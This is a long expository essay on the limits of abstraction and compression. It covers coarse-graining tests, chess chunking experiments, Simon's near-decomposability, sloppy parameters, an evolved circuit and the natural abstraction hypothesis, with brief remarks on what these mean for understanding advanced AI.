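# The limits of compression and abstraction: systems that resist simplification, and what they mean for human reasoning

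## What an abstraction keeps and what it discards

People reason about large systems using abstractions, which are descriptions that discard detail but keep what is needed to answer a chosen class of questions. A litre of air at room temperature and ordinary pressure, for example, contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Each molecule's position and velocity take six numbers, so recording them all at 32 bits a number takes about 5 × 10²⁴ bits. A computer that read a trillion bits a second would need about 150,000 years to read the record once. An engineer who wants to know how hard the air pushes on a piston, or what happens when the piston halves the volume at a steady temperature, can work from just the pressure, volume and temperature. These three numbers take up 96 bits in the same format, and a one-line equation, the ideal gas law, relates them.

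Information theory, physics and computer science each have results showing that short descriptions of some systems fail in one way or another. People often draw conclusions from these results about what humans can understand or control, including advanced AI. Whether those conclusions follow depends on which kind of short description fails, and distinguishing the kinds requires some definitions.

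### Abstraction and coarse-graining

The engineer's three numbers are useless for many other questions. Nobody can use them to work out where a particular molecule will be in a second, or whether a draught is crossing the container. To study draughts, a physicist keeps a separate set of numbers for each small cell of air, which makes the description longer.

The online essay *What is Abstraction?* makes this dependence part of its definition. An abstraction of a detailed model keeps exactly the information that bears on a chosen set of queries, meaning questions whose answers are probabilities, and discards the rest. A street map of New York omits potholes, water mains and road widths, but a visitor can still use it to find the shortest way from Times Square to Central Park. The essay also acknowledges that anything can count as an abstraction of anything if one may take any piece of information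 about a system and define the queries as whatever it happens to answer. So the definition has content only if somebody fixes the queries beforehand, or can show that one small summary answers a great many of them, as the gas numbers do.

A coarse-graining is a rule *f* that maps many detailed states *x* to one summary state *z* = *f*(*x*). For example, countless arrangements of molecules share the same pressure, volume and temperature. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) points out that the summary cannot change unless the detailed state changes, but the detailed state can change a great deal without changing the summary.

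Every coarse-graining is an abstraction, but not every abstraction is a coarse-graining. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (Millidge, 2021) gives the frictionless plane of school physics as the counterexample. No grouping of a real plane's states produces a plane without friction. The physicist deliberately puts a false assumption into the model, and it does no harm as long as friction hardly affects the answers.

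### The update-and-summarise test

A summary of the present is much more useful if one can carry it forward without going back to the details. Let *F* be the rule that takes the system's detailed state to the next one, and let *G* be a proposed rule for updating the summary. The coarse-graining passes the test if

*f*(*F*(*x*)) = *G*(*f*(*x*)) for every detailed state *x*.

The condition is that updating the system and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising it and then updating the summary. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, state it in a general form that also covers systems with random behaviour. Mathematicians call the property lumpability when the system is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities of its next state depend only on its present state.

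For example, a counter might run from 0 to 11, adding one at each step and returning to 0 after 11. Summarising its state as even or odd passes the test, because *G* is just "switch". The test fails if the summary is low (0 to 5) or high (6 to 11). The states 2 and 5 are both low, but 2 is followed by 3, which is low, and 5 is followed by 6, which is high. A rule that takes only "low" as its input can't give the correct next summary for both.

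A useful coarse-graining must pass this test and also keep apart states for which the chosen questions have different answers. Liu and Zhang observe that a coarse-graining that sends every detailed state to a single summary state meets conditions of this kind trivially. Such a summary never changes, so nothing can contradict it, but it can't help answer any question.

Real summaries seldom pass the test exactly, so Liu and Zhang measure the mismatch. They pick a distance between summary states, compare the two sides of the equation across a stated range of detailed states, and accept the coarse-graining if the largest gap is within a tolerance δ that the modeller has set. The choice of range can change the result, because states with the same summary can behave differently. Air with all its molecules crowded into one corner of a box can have the same number of molecules and the same average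 energy as air spread evenly, but it will behave quite differently a moment later. *Public static what is abstraction*, a later write-up of the same essay, notes that nobody expects the usual summary of a fluid to hold in such a case. These arrangements make up a vanishing share of the possible ones, so engineers can ignore them, but a test over every state would include them.

A more lenient test compares forecasts. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* counts a summary as a self-contained level if the system's entire detailed past predicts the summary's future no better than the summary's own past does. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, illustrate the idea with a computer that executes the command *c* = *a* + *b*. Anyone who knows *a* and *b* can predict *c*, and knowing the spin of the electrons in the transistors doesn't improve the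 prediction. The low/high summary of the counter, which failed the earlier test, passes this one. The length of the current run of lows or highs reveals the counter's exact position, and six successive readings are enough to work it out. The forecaster therefore gains accuracy by keeping a longer record.

### Length, time and error

More generally, a description has a length, a time it takes to use, and some amount of error, and it can do well on one of these and very badly on another. This is easy to overlook with the gas summary because it does so well on all three.

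A reader's comment on *What is Abstraction?* describes a summary that keeps only the relevant information about a system but encrypts it, with the key available only as the solution to an extremely hard computational problem. The summary is short and omits nothing that matters, but it is useless to anyone who needs an answer soon. The essay's author replied that the definition of abstraction had assumed unlimited computing power, and expected that a version for reasoners with limited computing power would exclude information scrambled this thoroughly.

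Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build the time limit into the measure itself. (Epiplexity is their word for the structure that an observer with bounded computing time can find in data.) They consider only programs that finish within a time limit *T*, and among these they look for the one with the smallest total of two lengths. *Compositional Objectives* (2026), which builds on their work, writes the total for data *D* as

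MDL_*T*(*D*) = min over *P* of { ℓ(*P*) + E[−log₂ *p*_*P*(*D*)] },

where ℓ(*P*) is the length of the program *P* in bits and the other term is the expected number of bits it takes to encode the data using the program's predictions. Poor predictions raise the encoding term, so this formula turns error into length, while time enters as a ceiling. A higher ceiling admits more programs. A sequence of digits that comes from a short but slow program looks like noise to an observer who has only a second to spend on it, and turns out to be highly regular for one who can wait. How much of a thing is structure and how much is randomness therefore depends partly on the time available for computing.

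Millidge describes an abstraction's errors as leaks, a term borrowed from programmers. His measure compares the real system with the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the probability distribution over detailed states that agrees with the summary and assumes as little as possible beyond it. The measure is the average divergence between the two sets of answers, with each question weighted by how likely it is. A score of zero means the summary is perfect for that set of questions. The same summary may leak badly for another set, and Millidge expects abstractions of real systems to almost always leak a little.

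### Lossless and lossy compression

Compression shortens a description, and it can be lossless or lossy. The original can be recovered exactly after lossless compression, but only approximately after lossy compression. Huffman coding, a standard lossless method for text files, assigns shorter codes to more common characters. The limit for any lossless method is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Music files usually use lossy compression. The software drops sounds that human ears detect poorly, so the result works well for listeners but not for a researcher looking for ultrasound.

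Abstractions of physical systems nearly always discard information, so a system can have a useful simplification even if it has no shorter exact description. For example, the exact record of the molecules in a litre of still air cannot be shortened by much, because their positions are close to random, but an engineer can still describe the air usefully with three numbers. An argument that a system resists simplification because its exact description cannot be shortened therefore needs a further premise about which questions people want to ask.

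### Working memory and the chess experiments

A big enough computer could, in principle, work from the details instead of a summary, but people can't, because working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, is very small. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, put its capacity at about five chunks. A chunk is a group of elements that memory handles as one unit. In an example from the Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power*, someone who knows pi has one thing to remember when given ten digits of pi, but ten things when given ten unrelated digits.

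Chase and Simon proposed that working memory holds only a label for each chunk, and that the label leads to the full pattern in long-term memory. Chunking is thus compression with a codebook. A large codebook, built up over years of practice, allows the message to be short. The usual estimate is that a chess master knows about 50,000 chunks.

To study chunks, Chase and Simon tested a master, a strong amateur (a "Class A" player in the American ratings) and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. Some positions came from real games between advanced players. For others, the experimenters randomly rearranged the pieces from real positions. The table gives the average number of pieces each player put on the right square at the first attempt. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet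 and Simon (1996) later read the random-board figures off the published graph.

| Player | Real middle game (24–26 pieces) | Real end game (12–15 pieces) | Random middle game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Class A | 8 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The master's advantage was large in real middle games and absent on random boards, where all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master had a stock of familiar configurations, and scattering the pieces destroyed nearly all of them. A generally better memory would have helped on random boards too. The experiment had only three players, but it reproduced earlier work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, whose masters and grandmasters put back 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly.

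Textbooks took the random-board result to mean that experts lose their whole advantage when the material is meaningless. Simon himself helped correct this claim when he and Gobet collected 13 experiments with random positions and found that the strongest group had beaten the weakest in all but the 1973 study. Most of the differences were not statistically significant within a single experiment, because both the effect and the groups were small. Players rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess strength, recalled about one more piece from a random position, compared with about five more from a real game. Gobet and Simon also checked whether masters simply guess more often, and found no sign of it in the number of pieces that players put on wrong squares.

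*Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) extended the check to music, programming, sport and other fields. Experts did better on random material in 49 of 55 experiments. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for publication bias. It was highest in music, at 0.69, probably because the material was less random. Several of the music tests used five notes with only nine possible places on the stave.

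The correction fits the chunking account better than the original finding did. A few familiar patterns will appear by chance on any scrambled board, and a player who knows more patterns is more likely to recognise them. In Gobet and Simon's computer simulations, recall of random positions rose slowly as the program learned more chunks from real games. Expertise still helps far more when the material has regularities that experts can use.

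The master's recall of 16 pieces shows that the real positions had structure. The beginner remembered only four because a beginner lacks the chunks to use that structure. The master had the chunks but did poorly on the random boards because the structure was missing. The two failures would look much the same to an onlooker.

Larger systems raise the same difficulty. Rosas and colleagues remark that even a full description of a system's smallest parts and their interactions may not reveal its higher levels, and they cite deep learning models as a dramatic example. Someone may fail to simplify such a system for several reasons. The system may have no short description at all. It may have a short description that takes as long to use as running the system, because there is no substantial shortcut to the system's later states (computational irreducibility). It may have a summary that is quick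 to use but whose errors grow until the forecasts are worthless. Or a good abstraction may exist that nobody has found yet. These situations call for different evidence and leave people with different options, so the first question to settle is in which senses a system can lack a usable abstraction.

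## Why simple descriptions of large systems often work

Many large systems have usable abstractions, and the reasons for this also indicate where to expect exceptions. Simon (1962) gave one reason in *The Architecture of Complexity*. In many systems, the components within each part interact strongly, but the parts interact only weakly with one another. He called this property near-decomposability. Physicists later worked out another reason, which is that large-scale behaviour often hardly depends on most of the numbers that describe the small parts.

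### Rooms and cubicles

Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Thick walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, the temperature varies widely between cubicles. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but some rooms may still be much warmer than others. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

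If all the cubicles are the same size, the temperature *T*_i of cubicle *i* changes at the rate

d*T*_i/d*t* = Σ_j *r*_ij (*T*_j − *T*_i),

where *r*_ij measures how easily heat flows between cubicles *i* and *j*. Simon made up coefficients for eight cubicles in three rooms. He used 100 for two cubicles on either side of a partition, 1 or 2 for two cubicles on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles with no common wall. With these numbers, temperature differences inside a room die away at least fifty times as fast as the difference between the two outermost rooms. Once the rooms have settled, three thermometers are enough to follow the building from then on, instead of eight.

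Simon and Ando had proved the general result the year before. In a nearly decomposable system, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through aggregates, such as their average temperature. The room averages are therefore a coarse-graining that approximately passes the update-and-summarise test. The approximation is worse before temperatures even out within each room, because a hot cubicle next to a neighbouring room can lose heat faster than one would predict from the room's average.

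Chemistry has the same pattern. Breaking a typical covalent bond, the kind that holds a molecule together, takes 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, but breaking a hydrogen bond between molecules takes only about 10. Simon's explanation is that atoms use up their capacity for strong bonds within the molecule. Water molecules, for example, attract one another only weakly because their atoms can't form further covalent bonds. Electrical forces are likewise much stronger than gravity, but positive and negative charges cancel inside small bodies, so astronomers can mostly work with gravity alone.

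Simon generalised this into his "empty world hypothesis" that most things are only weakly connected to most other things. If so, a tolerable description can leave out nearly all possible interactions. But he also pointed out that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems. If they are common in nature, something must favour them.

### Hora and Tempus

Simon explains this with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, and if the phone rings before he finishes, the unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but an interruption undoes only the one he is working on.

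Suppose the phone rings with probability *p* while either man is adding a part. To get *n* parts in a row without an interruption, he must on average add

((1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1) / *p*

parts, including those he loses. When *p* is 0.01, this comes to about 2.3 million for Tempus. Hora needs about 10.6 for each assembly, or about 1,170 for the watch, so he is about 2,000 times as fast. Simon's own rough estimate was 4,000. He counted each of Hora's attempts as five parts' work, which is the average loss when the phone rings, but nine attempts in ten succeed and take all ten parts.

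Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. At one interruption per thousand parts, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. If the phone never rang, Tempus would be slightly faster, because Hora also has to fit his subassemblies together.

Simon warned against taking the number seriously for biology, but he concluded that a complex form can arise much sooner if there are stable intermediate forms. Nobody has to plan these forms, because whatever is stable stays around and becomes material for the next step. On this account, hierarchies are common because they are the complex forms that have had time to evolve.

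Simon's watchmaker parable explains why large systems would consist of parts that can hold together on their own. It doesn't show that these parts will interact weakly once assembled, and the parts of a working watch do affect one another. Simon relied on examples such as chemical bonds to support the claim that interactions between parts are weak.

### Most combinations of parameters hardly matter

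Averages over a room compress a system's states. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes this from compression of a system's parameters, the fixed numbers in a model, such as the rate of a chemical reaction. The paper describes parameter-space compression as the case where large-scale behaviour depends on only a few combinations of the small-scale parameters. Many different microscopic models can then share one large-scale description.

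Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, measured this with the Fisher information matrix. Suppose that a model with parameters θ gives each possible observation *x* the probability *P*_θ(*x*). The matrix has the entries

*g*_μν = −Σ_*x* *P*_θ(*x*) ∂² log *P*_θ(*x*) / ∂θ_μ ∂θ_ν.

If the parameters change by small amounts δθ, the sum Σ *g*_μν δθ_μ δθ_ν measures how easily the data would reveal the change. The matrix's eigenvectors are independent combinations of parameters, and each eigenvalue gives the model's sensitivity to one combination. Physicists call a combination "stiff" if its eigenvalue is large and "sloppy" if it is small.

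For example, a model might have two parameters, *a* and *b*, and predict only their sum, with random noise of variance 1. All four entries of its Fisher information matrix are 1, and the eigenvalues are 2, which corresponds to raising *a* and *b* equally, and 0, which corresponds to raising one and lowering the other equally. The second change leaves the sum the same, so no amount of data could reveal it.

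Machta and colleagues applied the matrix to particles hopping along a line of sites. Seven parameters set the chances that a particle stays put or jumps up to three sites in either direction. After one step, measuring the density of particles at each site gives one of the seven parameters directly, and all the eigenvalues are equal. After several steps, the eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude. The parameter combinations that still matter most are the rate at which particles appear or disappear, their average drift, and how fast they spread out. These are the three terms of the ordinary diffusion equation. Finer features of the hopping rule, such as its skewness, become increasingly hard to detect. Similarly, we can predict how particles diffuse in water without knowing the bond angle of a water molecule, and we can't work out that angle from a diffusion measurement.

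*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) analysed 17 existing models of biological processes such as metabolism, daily rhythms and signalling inside cells, with from about ten to more than 200 parameters each. For each model, the researchers computed how much the predicted concentrations of molecules over time would change if the parameters moved slightly from their published values. The eigenvalues, which measure how sensitive the predictions are to different combinations of parameters, spanned many powers of ten in every model. In all but one, the largest was more than a million times the smallest. They were spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so there was no clear cutoff between the combinations that matter and those that don't.

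One of the 17 models described how rat cells respond to growth factors. Earlier researchers had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments, and every parameter remained uncertain by more than a factor of 50. The model still predicted quite precisely how active a protein called ERK would be when a drug blocked one branch of the signalling network. Gutenkunst and colleagues then calculated how precise this prediction would be if the parameters were measured directly instead. Only 24 of the 48 parameters affect it.

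| What the modeller knows | Prediction of ERK activity |
|---|---|
| A joint fit to 14 experiments, with no parameter known to within a factor of 50 | Tight |
| All 24 relevant parameters, each to within 25% | Tight |
| 23 of them to that precision, and one only to within a factor of 1,000 | Probably useless |

The joint fit works because it constrains the stiff combinations of parameters, while leaving the sloppy ones loosely constrained. Measuring parameters directly doesn't target the stiff combinations, so one missing measurement can leave one of them undetermined. For about 18 of the 24 parameters, leaving just that one unmeasured would ruin the prediction.

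A model with few important combinations of parameters may still have many important parameters. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that the important, or "stiff", combinations tend to mix nearly all the parameters, so they don't identify parts a modeller could drop. A biologist can use such a model to predict what a cell will do, but doesn't get a shorter list of what is going on inside it. Near-decomposability does provide a shorter list, because it divides the system into parts a person can study separately.

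How insensitive a model is to its parameters also depends on what is measured. Neither of the physical models that Machta and colleagues studied has a marked hierarchy of sloppy parameter combinations when every small-scale detail is observed. The hierarchy appears when the observations pool many steps or skip most of the sites, and experiments that measure one parameter at a time won't show it. *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) describes how new experiments chosen to pin down the loose parameters can depend on mechanisms that the model left out. The model then fits the new data badly, although it was adequate for the earlier experiments.

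### Strong coupling and critical points

A system is not nearly decomposable if the links between its parts are as strong as the links within them. If thin partitions replaced the thick walls in Simon's building, heat would move between rooms as easily as within them. There would be no stage at which each room had its own temperature, so three thermometers would no longer be enough.

Simon noted an exception of this kind in economics. Most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but consumption is strongly linked to most of the economy, so an economist has to treat it separately. Paul Cilliers of the University of Stellenbosch, introducing a reprint of Simon's essay, thought the general assumption "a little optimistic". He argued that the links that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict even if there are few of them. This is a fair objection to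 counting links or comparing their average strengths, because a link that is usually weak can matter a great deal under particular conditions.

Critical points are a subtler case. A magnet, for example, loses its magnetisation above a critical temperature. Physicists study this with the Ising model, a grid of sites that each have a "spin" pointing up or down and tending to align with nearby spins. Distant regions of the grid are nearly independent when the temperature is far from critical, but close to it, patches of aligned spins occur at every size, and the state of one region gives information about regions far away. The grid then can't be divided into blocks that can be treated separately.

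Parameter-space compression still works at a critical point. Machta and colleagues simulated a 64 × 64 grid of spins at its critical point, with 13 parameters for the magnetic field and the couplings between nearby spins. They computed the Fisher information matrix using every site, then repeated the calculation with fewer and fewer sites. The two eigenvalues corresponding to the distance from the critical temperature and the magnetic field hardly shrank. The others shrank with every step, so two numbers still govern the large-scale pattern. A critical point removes the separation into parts and makes the system extremely sensitive to those two numbers.

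Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, extends the idea to ecosystems and financial markets. He argues that as a system approaches a major transition, it recovers more slowly from shocks and its parts become more correlated. He reports that different assets moved increasingly together before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. If so, a risk model that treats assets as nearly independent may work for years and fail shortly before a crash. Sornette is more hopeful, because he regards the rising correlation as a usable warning sign.

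### Thompson's evolved circuit

Engineers deliberately make near-decomposable systems because they couldn't design them otherwise. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how they usually break a system into parts they can understand individually, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels. Thompson wanted to see what a search without these restrictions would produce.

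He had an evolutionary algorithm configure a 10 × 10 corner of a chip whose cells software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz signal by holding its output at a steady 5 volts for one and at zero for the other. It had no clock to time the signals with, and each cell passes a signal on in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times shorter than the signals' periods.

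A string of 1,800 bits specified each design. The algorithm started with 50 random strings, tried each design on the real chip, and scored how differently the chip responded to the two signals. It then bred a new generation, favouring the better designs and adding random mutations. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, and the best circuit appeared to work perfectly after about 4,100.

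Thompson first traced the wiring to find out which cells mattered. Only about half of the circuit had a connected path to the output. He then held cells at constant values, keeping each change that did not harm the circuit's performance, until he could hold no more constant. A core of 32 cells remained, and a few of them had no wired path to the output. Holding one of these constant made the circuit work much worse. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

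The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked within the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but its output became unsteady outside that range. When Thompson moved the best design to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

A wiring diagram is normally a very good abstraction of a digital chip, but here it left out interactions that the circuit needed. Yet anyone can describe the circuit's behaviour in a sentence, at least within its temperature range. The algorithm's score rewarded a clean output and ignored internal organisation, so the circuit evolved a simple output produced by a tangle of feedback loops. Some of the internal detail didn't matter, since Thompson could hold 68 of the 100 cells constant without affecting performance.

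### When evolution produces modules

Living things also come from an undirected search, and biologists find many modules in them, which are nearly independent subsystems with their own functions. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon suggested that the difference lies in how the goal changes over time. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* summarises evidence from simulations that evolution towards a constant goal usually produces networks without modules. Even a network that starts out modular soon acquires connections that improve its performance and blur the boundaries between modules.

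Modules appear when the goal keeps changing but each new goal combines the same sub-goals in a different way. For example, a circuit might at first have to detect whether two pairs of inputs both contain a mismatch, and later whether at least one pair does. A circuit with a separate mismatch detector for each pair only has to change how it combines their results. In the simulations, the networks developed one module for each sub-goal and quickly rewired the connections between modules when the goal changed. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) followed the early simulations of logic circuits and RNA with a model simple enough to solve mathematically. The model offers a mechanism by which evolution can be much faster under goals of this kind than under a constant goal, as it was in the simulations.

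Changing goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for modularity to evolve, though. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that modules can arise when one set of genes must produce several patterns of activity, for example in different tissues of the same plant. The organism has to gain new patterns without losing the old ones, and modules keep the two from interfering. The simulations in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* alternated between target patterns, but modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters, nor did it increase when only half of the genes were involved in the changing target.

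Other explanations of modularity don't assume that it gives any advantage. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* mentions that modules may be a side effect of processes such as gene duplication. The results seem to depend on details of the goal, the network and the way it varies, so the fact that a search produced a system, such as a trained neural network, is weak evidence about whether the system has separable parts.

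### Have scientists mostly studied what simplifies?

Simon himself suggested that if some important systems are complex without being hierarchical, people may largely fail to notice or understand them, because following all the interactions would exceed their memory and ability to calculate. He left open whether people understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it looks hierarchical because they miss the parts that are not. Sornette similarly criticizes research on risk, comparing it to a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is there.

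The biological evidence is open to this objection. Gutenkunst and colleagues took most of their models from a public database, and the builders of each model had already chosen which molecules and reactions to include. Their result is about models of cells, and they acknowledge that a model can fit well and still be wrong, for instance when it uses one pathway to represent two in the real cell. Their case is stronger because every model they examined was sloppy, and because the original modellers had mostly not fitted the parameters systematically.

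Bartosz Milewski, a physicist, puts the objection differently in a 2020 essay. A living thing needs a boundary between itself and its surroundings, and he thinks it also needs a model of those surroundings. Life could therefore arise only where the world can be decomposed. He doubts that it can be decomposed at every scale, and points out that nobody can split a proton into separate quarks. On his argument, though, our everyday surroundings do decompose. Simon's worry is more troubling in practice, because it allows systems that resist simplification, such as Thompson's circuit on its ordinary chip, to exist alongside ones that don't.

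Some of the evidence does not depend on which systems scientists chose to study. The diffusion result follows from the mathematics of adding up many small steps, and the watchmaker calculation follows from its assumptions about interruptions. Simon considered the evolutionary argument "at least half the truth". These arguments apply wherever their conditions hold. Researchers can check the conditions in a particular system by measuring how strongly its parts interact, computing its sensitivity to its parameters, or disabling components one at a time. The selection objection does weaken the more casual argument that because science has simplified so many systems, it will probably simplify the next one too. Past successes are not a random sample, so they are poor evidence about a system no one has examined.

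## Whether different observers would find the same abstractions

Simon's doubt about whether hierarchy is in the world or in the observer applies to any abstraction. Anyone who studied a gas for long enough might use pressure and temperature, or these summaries might suit only creatures with human senses and purposes. If another kind of mind used quite different summaries, people might find it hard to learn what it knew or to tell it what they wanted.

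### Dennett's real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that a pattern exists in data, and is real, if it allows a description of the data shorter than a list of every item, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

Dennett illustrates this with a frame of 900 black and white dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces a series of black bars. Random noise then changes some of the dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. One can instead describe the bars, which takes few bits, and then list the exceptions. With an efficient code, the exceptions take about 70 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong, 420 if 10% are, and 730 if 25% are. If half are wrong, the exceptions alone take about 900 bits, so the frame has no pattern in Dennett's sense, even though the same program printed it.

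Dennett argues that giving frames names, such as "F", would not let us describe every frame briefly. A naming system has to cover every possible frame of 900 dots, and the names would then be as long as the listings.

Real patterns can still be hard to see. If someone rewrites the dots as a string of hexadecimal digits, most people will not notice the pattern. Dennett also describes a configuration of about ten trillion cells in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one fixed rule. The configuration works as a computer that plays chess. An observer who realises this can predict much of what it will do by thinking about chess moves, while one who doesn't sees only flickering dots.

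Two observers can also find different patterns in the same data and both be right. Suppose Jones and Brown are betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but each bet takes him much more calculation. Both make money, and Dennett counts both patterns as real. Which one is better depends on how much money a wrong bet loses and how much work the calculation takes. Patterns are therefore objective under Dennett's test, but different observers may not settle on the same ones.

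McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objects that the test admits too many patterns. Measurements of the height of the sea's surface, for example, show a huge bulge at the equator, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. They also show broad hills and valleys caused by unevenness in the Earth's gravity, which leaves the sea around Iceland about 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka. But mathematically, one can subtract any pattern from the data and call the remainder noise. McAllister argues that compression can't identify which patterns correspond to something in the world, because how well a pattern compresses the data depends on the noise that happens to accompany it. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all patterns are.

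But Dennett's test excludes most of these arbitrary splits. A pattern unrelated to the black bars will get about half the dots wrong, so using it doesn't shorten the description. McAllister's argument works better against the idea that compression reveals causes than against Dennett's claim that some patterns are useful for prediction. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross had tried to exclude more patterns by counting a pattern as real only if no more economical one makes the same predictions. McAllister replies that this leaves only one real pattern in each dataset, for no good reason, and the sea-level data are a fair example in his favor.

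### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth makes a stronger claim than Dennett's. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of his natural abstraction hypothesis, describes it as the claim that there are fairly small summaries, useful for prediction, on which a wide variety of minds should converge. One reason to expect this convergence is that distant things mostly affect each other through a few variables. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but the position of each hair on the cat makes no difference that the mouse could predict. An animal with quite different senses would need to know much the same things about the cat. Near-decomposability would also make convergence more likely, since it limits how much detail about one part of a system is needed to predict another.

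Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a mathematical form. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Suppose that a system has two observable parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** the parts are independent given Λ, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
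- **Redundancy:** each part on its own is enough to recover Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

Real cases usually meet these conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. An observer can find the temperature of the whole gas by measuring any sizeable region. Once the observer knows it, examining the molecules in one region provides almost no further information about those in a distant one.

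A coin lets us check both conditions with numbers. Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias θ, the probability of heads, and initially considers every value of θ equally likely. Let *X*₁ be the first 500 tosses and *X*₂ the last 500. If the first half contains 400 heads, they should expect about 400 in the second, so the halves are not independent. But someone who already knows that θ is 0.8 learns nothing about the second half from the first. The bias therefore meets the mediation condition exactly.

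The coin's bias, θ, approximately meets the redundancy condition. The share of heads in either half of the 1,000 tosses estimates θ with a standard error of √(θ(1 − θ)/500), which is at most 0.022, so both halves give nearly the same answer. This wouldn't work if each part were a single toss, because one toss provides very little information about θ. A looser version of redundancy requires only that θ be recoverable after leaving out any one toss, and the other 999 are enough for that. Wentworth and Lorell still recommend large groups, because the error bounds they can prove get worse as the number of parts grows.

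### What the theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ but may explain them with different latents, both of which meet the mediation condition. They prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. When her latent is a function of his, anyone who knows the value of his can in principle work out the value of hers.

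We can see why a natural latent is enough by fixing any value of Bob's latent. Given that value, the two parts are independent, so Alice's reading of *X*₁ is independent of her reading of *X*₂. But redundancy means her two readings always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines the value of Alice's.

The converse holds because Bob can choose his latent. He could use the whole of *X*₁, since *X*₂ can't add anything to what he already knows about *X*₁. Alice's latent must then be a function of *X*₁. He could also use *X*₂, so her latent must be a function of both *X*₁ and *X*₂ separately, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each latent determines the other.

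The result is robust to small errors. In another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, one person tracks a coin's bias and another tracks only whether heads or tails is in the majority. With two batches of 1,000 tosses, seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. With two batches of 500, the figures are about 0.08 and 0.16 bits.

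The theorem doesn't establish that natural latents exist in any particular system. Two single tosses of the coin, for example, have no exact natural latent. All four outcomes are possible, so the only variable that can be determined from each toss alone is a constant, and a constant can't explain why the tosses tend to match. Even where natural latents exist, the theorem doesn't show that people or machines learn them. Wentworth and Lorell expect them to, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between the parts, but they present this as an intuition.

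### The 2023 critique

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's earlier work in 2023 and thought it supported the hypothesis less than many readers believed. One complaint was that its theorems dealt with infinite limits, while useful abstractions have a limited range. How fast a gear is turning matters to someone a few feet away, but noise wipes out this information long before it could reach another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and the 2025 theorem largely fixes the problem, because it applies to a finite number of parts and has explicit error bounds.

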